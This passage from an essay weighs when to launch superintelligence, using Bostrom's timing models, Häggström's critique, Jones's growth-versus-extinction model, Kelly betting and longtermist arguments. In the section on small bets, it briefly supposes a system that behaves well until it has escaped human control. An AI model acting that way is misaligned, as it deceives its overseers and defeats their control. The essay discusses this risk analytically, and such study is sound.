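At first, another year of research lowers the risk that launching will kill everyone by about five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but they would have had only a half chance of surviving the launch, so they lose much less by waiting than everyone else gains. After 9.4 years the risk is just under 19%, and another year would lower it by only about two points. That no longer outweighs the deaths during the year, so by this formula people should launch then.

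The table gives the best wait for other combinations.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 58 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years | 36 years |
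| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is very high and safety research is slow but not hopeless. If safety research is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, so a short wait is enough. If it achieves nothing, waiting doesn't help, and people gain from taking the risk immediately unless it is above 97%.

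So far every year of life has counted equally. Bostrom adds three refinements, one after another. People may care less about years in the distant future, life after a successful launch may be better, and an extra year may be worth less to someone who already expects a thousand. The next table shows their effect when researchers remove 10% of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | Risk today 20% | 50% | 80% |
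|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years also lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, while the danger of dying in the launch is near. The effect is much larger when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and researchers remove only 1% of it a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from zero to 29 years.

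The last row is meant to describe someone more cautious. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he takes the rate at which extra years lose value from studies in health economics. But leaving discounting aside, someone with these preferences would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double the rest of their life. Most people are surely more cautious than that. Even in this row, if the risk starts at 50%, the best launch date comes when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%.

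### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Researchers may learn more about making a system safe once they can study it directly. So Bostrom considers a model in which safety research is slow until the technology is ready, very fast for the next few months, fairly fast for a year and then slow again. In this model, the best time to pause is after developers build the system but before they release it widely. Most of the optimal pauses last between a few months and a few years.

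In one case, the technology is ten years away, the risk today is 20%, and researchers remove 5% of that risk each year until the technology arrives. The best pause once it arrives is less than four months. If people could also speed up development, it would be even better to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 8.7 years sooner than they otherwise would. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

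The case for hurrying rests on the guess that researchers will make rapid progress once they have the system. If they don't, people will have given up ten years of preparation for very little. The plan also requires developers to stop just when the system is most valuable and their rivals are close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading companies are only a few months apart, which gives any one of them little time to pause alone.

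Testing would help because people could launch early if the system looked safe and wait longer if it didn't. In one of his scenarios, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results.

He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military projects. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ends. Governments might need oppressive powers to enforce it, or might never lift it. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but racing ahead could also put AI in the hands of armies or tyrants, and the models include that outcome only if it kills people.

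### What the averages leave out

The basic model overstates the harm of waiting because its death rate is too high. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the population. Bostrom's figure of 2.5% is more than three times as high because he spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. If we use the actual death rate and researchers remove 10% of the risk each year, waiting another year is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 19%. The number theorist, who puts the risk at 10%, should then want to wait a few years, whereas under the original formula she should launch at once.

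The models also don't distinguish between a chance that everyone dies and the certainty that some people will. A reader of the paper imagined a launch that was sure to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. Almost everybody would call that launch monstrous, yet the simple model ranks it equally with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think that risking everyone's death is worse, because the 3% who survive the launch could have descendants.

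Bostrom answered that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Both points are reasonable, but the first supports his case less than he suggests, because companies would be building and launching the system. That is much closer to imposing a risk on strangers than to letting something happen.

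The comparison with surgery also fails because a heart patient chooses the operation and risks nobody else's life. Häggström's central complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is about consent. He thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The paper he criticizes doesn't discuss consent, which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He also doubts that the calculations reflect what people want. If people were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, he expects most would find the question absurd rather than answer 20%, or even 1%.

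Häggström is especially angry that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores future generations. He calls Bostrom's choice of a person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one view implies. Philosophers often study a difficult question by working out what a single view implies, and this is legitimate, but a busy politician may remember the paper's comparison to risky surgery and forget that it rests on a person-affecting view. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says that he had planned to include an analysis that counts future people, but set it aside for later work "which might never get done".

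In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom defended the narrower focus by pointing out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in later millennia. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critic is right. Most people wouldn't give up their pensions for people in the year 3000, but they would be appalled to learn that nobody will be alive then.

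The living also disagree about when to launch. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while the young and comfortable can wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as it should under many theories of justice, it should launch sooner. An old woman may prefer a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom thinks this roughly cancels out because her grandchildren may want a faster launch for hers. Häggström, at 58, has more to gain from speed than most people, who are younger, but he finds speeding up abhorrent.

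Readers pointed out two further omissions. The worst outcome in the models is death, whereas AI might leave people alive but enslaved or tortured. People might also learn to slow ageing without superintelligence. In one scenario where superintelligence is ready today with a 50% risk, Bostrom calculates that the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 if other medicine had already cut death rates as far as he expects superintelligence to. But he doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, which matters a great deal because anyone who wants to save the 170,000 people who die each day should compare superintelligence with the other ways of saving them.

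### Growth against extinction

AI companies also promise to make people richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. The working-paper version (Jones, 2023) supposes that AI could make consumption grow by 10% a year, but with a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it is used.

An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. A 1% chance of losing that year therefore costs about 6% of a year's consumption. People gain 10%, so they should go ahead. But as they get richer, each extra dollar means less to them and they will pay more dollars to stay alive. They should stop when

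value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

How soon the ratio rises from six to ten depends on γ, which economists use to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the last.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption rises to | Total chance of extinction |
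|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones called the one-in-three gamble in the first row surprising, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop at a ratio of five. The ratio is already six, so they should not use the AI at all, whichever row describes them.

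When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become. In Jones's formula, if γ is 2 and today's well-being is set at six units a year, the ceiling is seven. Someone offered infinite wealth tomorrow should therefore refuse it if the chance of dying is more than one in seven. The acceptable risk is much lower when the gain is finite. In a version where AI brings a single risk of extinction and then growth of 10% a year, people should accept a risk of only about 2% or less if γ is 2 or 3, compared with up to 33% if γ is 1.

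Nobody knows which γ would apply to people 55 times as rich as Americans are now. But most people would find it reckless to accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for more consumption, which is some evidence that γ is above 1. The acceptable risk may also depend on who is choosing. The people now deciding how fast to build AI are mostly very rich, but Jones points out that extra consumption is worth far more to people in the poorest countries, so they might reasonably accept a risk that rich people would refuse.

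This caution applies less to research that could lengthen lives. Jones writes that a gain in life expectancy is "in the same units" as a risk of death, so it doesn't lose value as extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, a person who valued every year equally would accept up to a 50% chance of dying in exchange. This explains much of the difference between his cautious results and Bostrom's. Greater wealth justifies at most a small risk of extinction unless γ is close to 1, but much longer lives could justify a large one, at least for people who care only about their own survival. So a company that defends a dangerous project by promising cures needs good evidence that it will produce them.

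### Betting everything

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared people who fear AI with opponents of nuclear power, whose caution may have done more harm than the reactors would have. In reply, the blogger Scott Alexander agreed that technology has been a very good bet for humanity, but argued that it is a mistake to stake everything on even a very good bet.

Suppose a gambler bets on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, winning as much as she stakes on heads and losing her stake on tails. If she stakes all her money on each of ten tosses, she ends with about six times her original money on average, but only because she has a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 times as much. Otherwise she ends with nothing. If she stakes a fifth of her money each time and gets six heads and four tails, she finishes 22% ahead and can keep playing. The *Kelly criterion*, a formula for choosing how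 much to stake, gives a fifth as the stake for this coin.

Leaded petrol and thalidomide were bad bets, but humanity mostly recovered and went on to make better ones. It couldn't recover from a technology that killed everyone. Alexander therefore argues that a good record with survivable risks doesn't show that people should take this risk of extinction. He doesn't rule out ever accepting such a risk, since almost any invention has some tiny chance of ending the world.

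Some of his readers objected that the Kelly criterion suits a gambler for whom each doubling of wealth is equally valuable, whereas someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything each time, because that gives the highest average return. They are right, so the formula can't settle the argument by itself. People first have to decide whether they want humanity to maximize its average outcome, however likely that makes ruin, which is again the dispute over fanaticism.

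Another reader recommended many small bets instead of one big one. Developers could release one system, see what happens and then build the next. This is sensible as long as we can survive every mistake. But releasing chatbots may not help us much in understanding a system clever enough to behave well until it has escaped human control.

The most important reply is that refusing a technology is also a gamble. A society can pursue a technology cautiously, but if it refuses altogether, it bets everything on the technology being as bad as the critics say. Without advanced AI, humanity might die out in a pandemic or war that AI would have helped to prevent.

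This is a good objection to refusing forever. It is weaker against waiting, because a society can reverse a decision to wait but not its own extinction. If humanity waits ten years, it risks only the disasters that might happen in that time, and it can still develop the technology afterwards. But someone who dies during those ten years loses everything that superintelligence might have given them. How much is at stake in a delay therefore depends on whether we consider humanity as a whole or each person now alive.

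### Who pays for delay

On a person-affecting view, each year of waiting for superintelligence would lead to about 62 million deaths, if the technology really would end most disease and ageing. Each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 82 million expected deaths. On these numbers alone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. On this view, waiting is justified while safety research is going well, but not for decades to remove the last fraction of a per cent.

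Longtermists care much less about the delay itself. Their main concern about waiting is that something else may destroy humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, but tends to increase it if those other risks are higher, because superintelligence could help prevent them.

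A small change to Bostrom's model shows how far apart the two views are. Suppose people want only to maximize humanity's chance of survival, and that a successful launch would remove every other existential risk. They should launch when the remaining risk from AI has fallen to

h/(h + r)

where *h* is the yearly risk from everything else. Ord's estimates of 1 in 6 for all risks and 1 in 10 for AI leave about 1 in 15 per century for the rest, or 0.07% a year. If researchers remove 10% of the AI risk each year, people should wait until it is about 0.65%. Starting from the number theorist's 10%, that takes 26 years, whereas Bostrom's original formula says to launch at once. If the other risks came to 1% a year, the wait would be only a little over a year.

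At the current rate, about 1.6 billion people would die during those 26 years. Longtermists who favour a long delay are asking a great deal of the living, especially the old and the sick. An early launch might kill the living too, but that risk justifies only part of the delay. The rest has to be for the sake of people who don't yet exist.

According to one argument from the effective altruism movement, impartial concern for the future doesn't support delaying AI development. If AI killed everyone, the AI systems might survive, settle other planets and live good lives of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilization. A utilitarian counts well-being equally whoever has it, so human extinction by AI wouldn't necessarily destroy the value of the future. On this account, people who say that delay is obviously right on utilitarian grounds are relying on a preference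 for the human species. Without that preference, the case depends mainly on the interests of people alive now, who may do better with faster progress if the risk is low.

AI systems might feel nothing, in which case a universe full of them would be worthless to a utilitarian, but they might also be happier than people. This possibility is a fair challenge to anyone who defends delaying research by adding up all future well-being. Critics replied that such systems would probably not care about what people value. The author answered that this objection assumes human values are the right standard, and that we don't know which future would contain more well-being.

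Uncertainty alone doesn't make delay pointless. In Bostrom's earlier calculation, reducing the risk of losing a billion-year future by one percentage point was worth ten million years of delay. If a future run by AI would be even 1% worse on average than one with people in it, the same reduction would still be worth 100,000 years. Defeating the utilitarian case for delay would require showing that the AI future would be at least very nearly as good on average, and nobody has shown that.

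People who aren't utilitarians don't have to settle the question. They can hold that killing eight billion people would be a terrible wrong even if the killers went on to flourish, and they can want humanity to continue because it is theirs. Total well-being doesn't capture these moral commitments, but many people hold them, and developers who propose to risk everyone's life have no right to ignore them.
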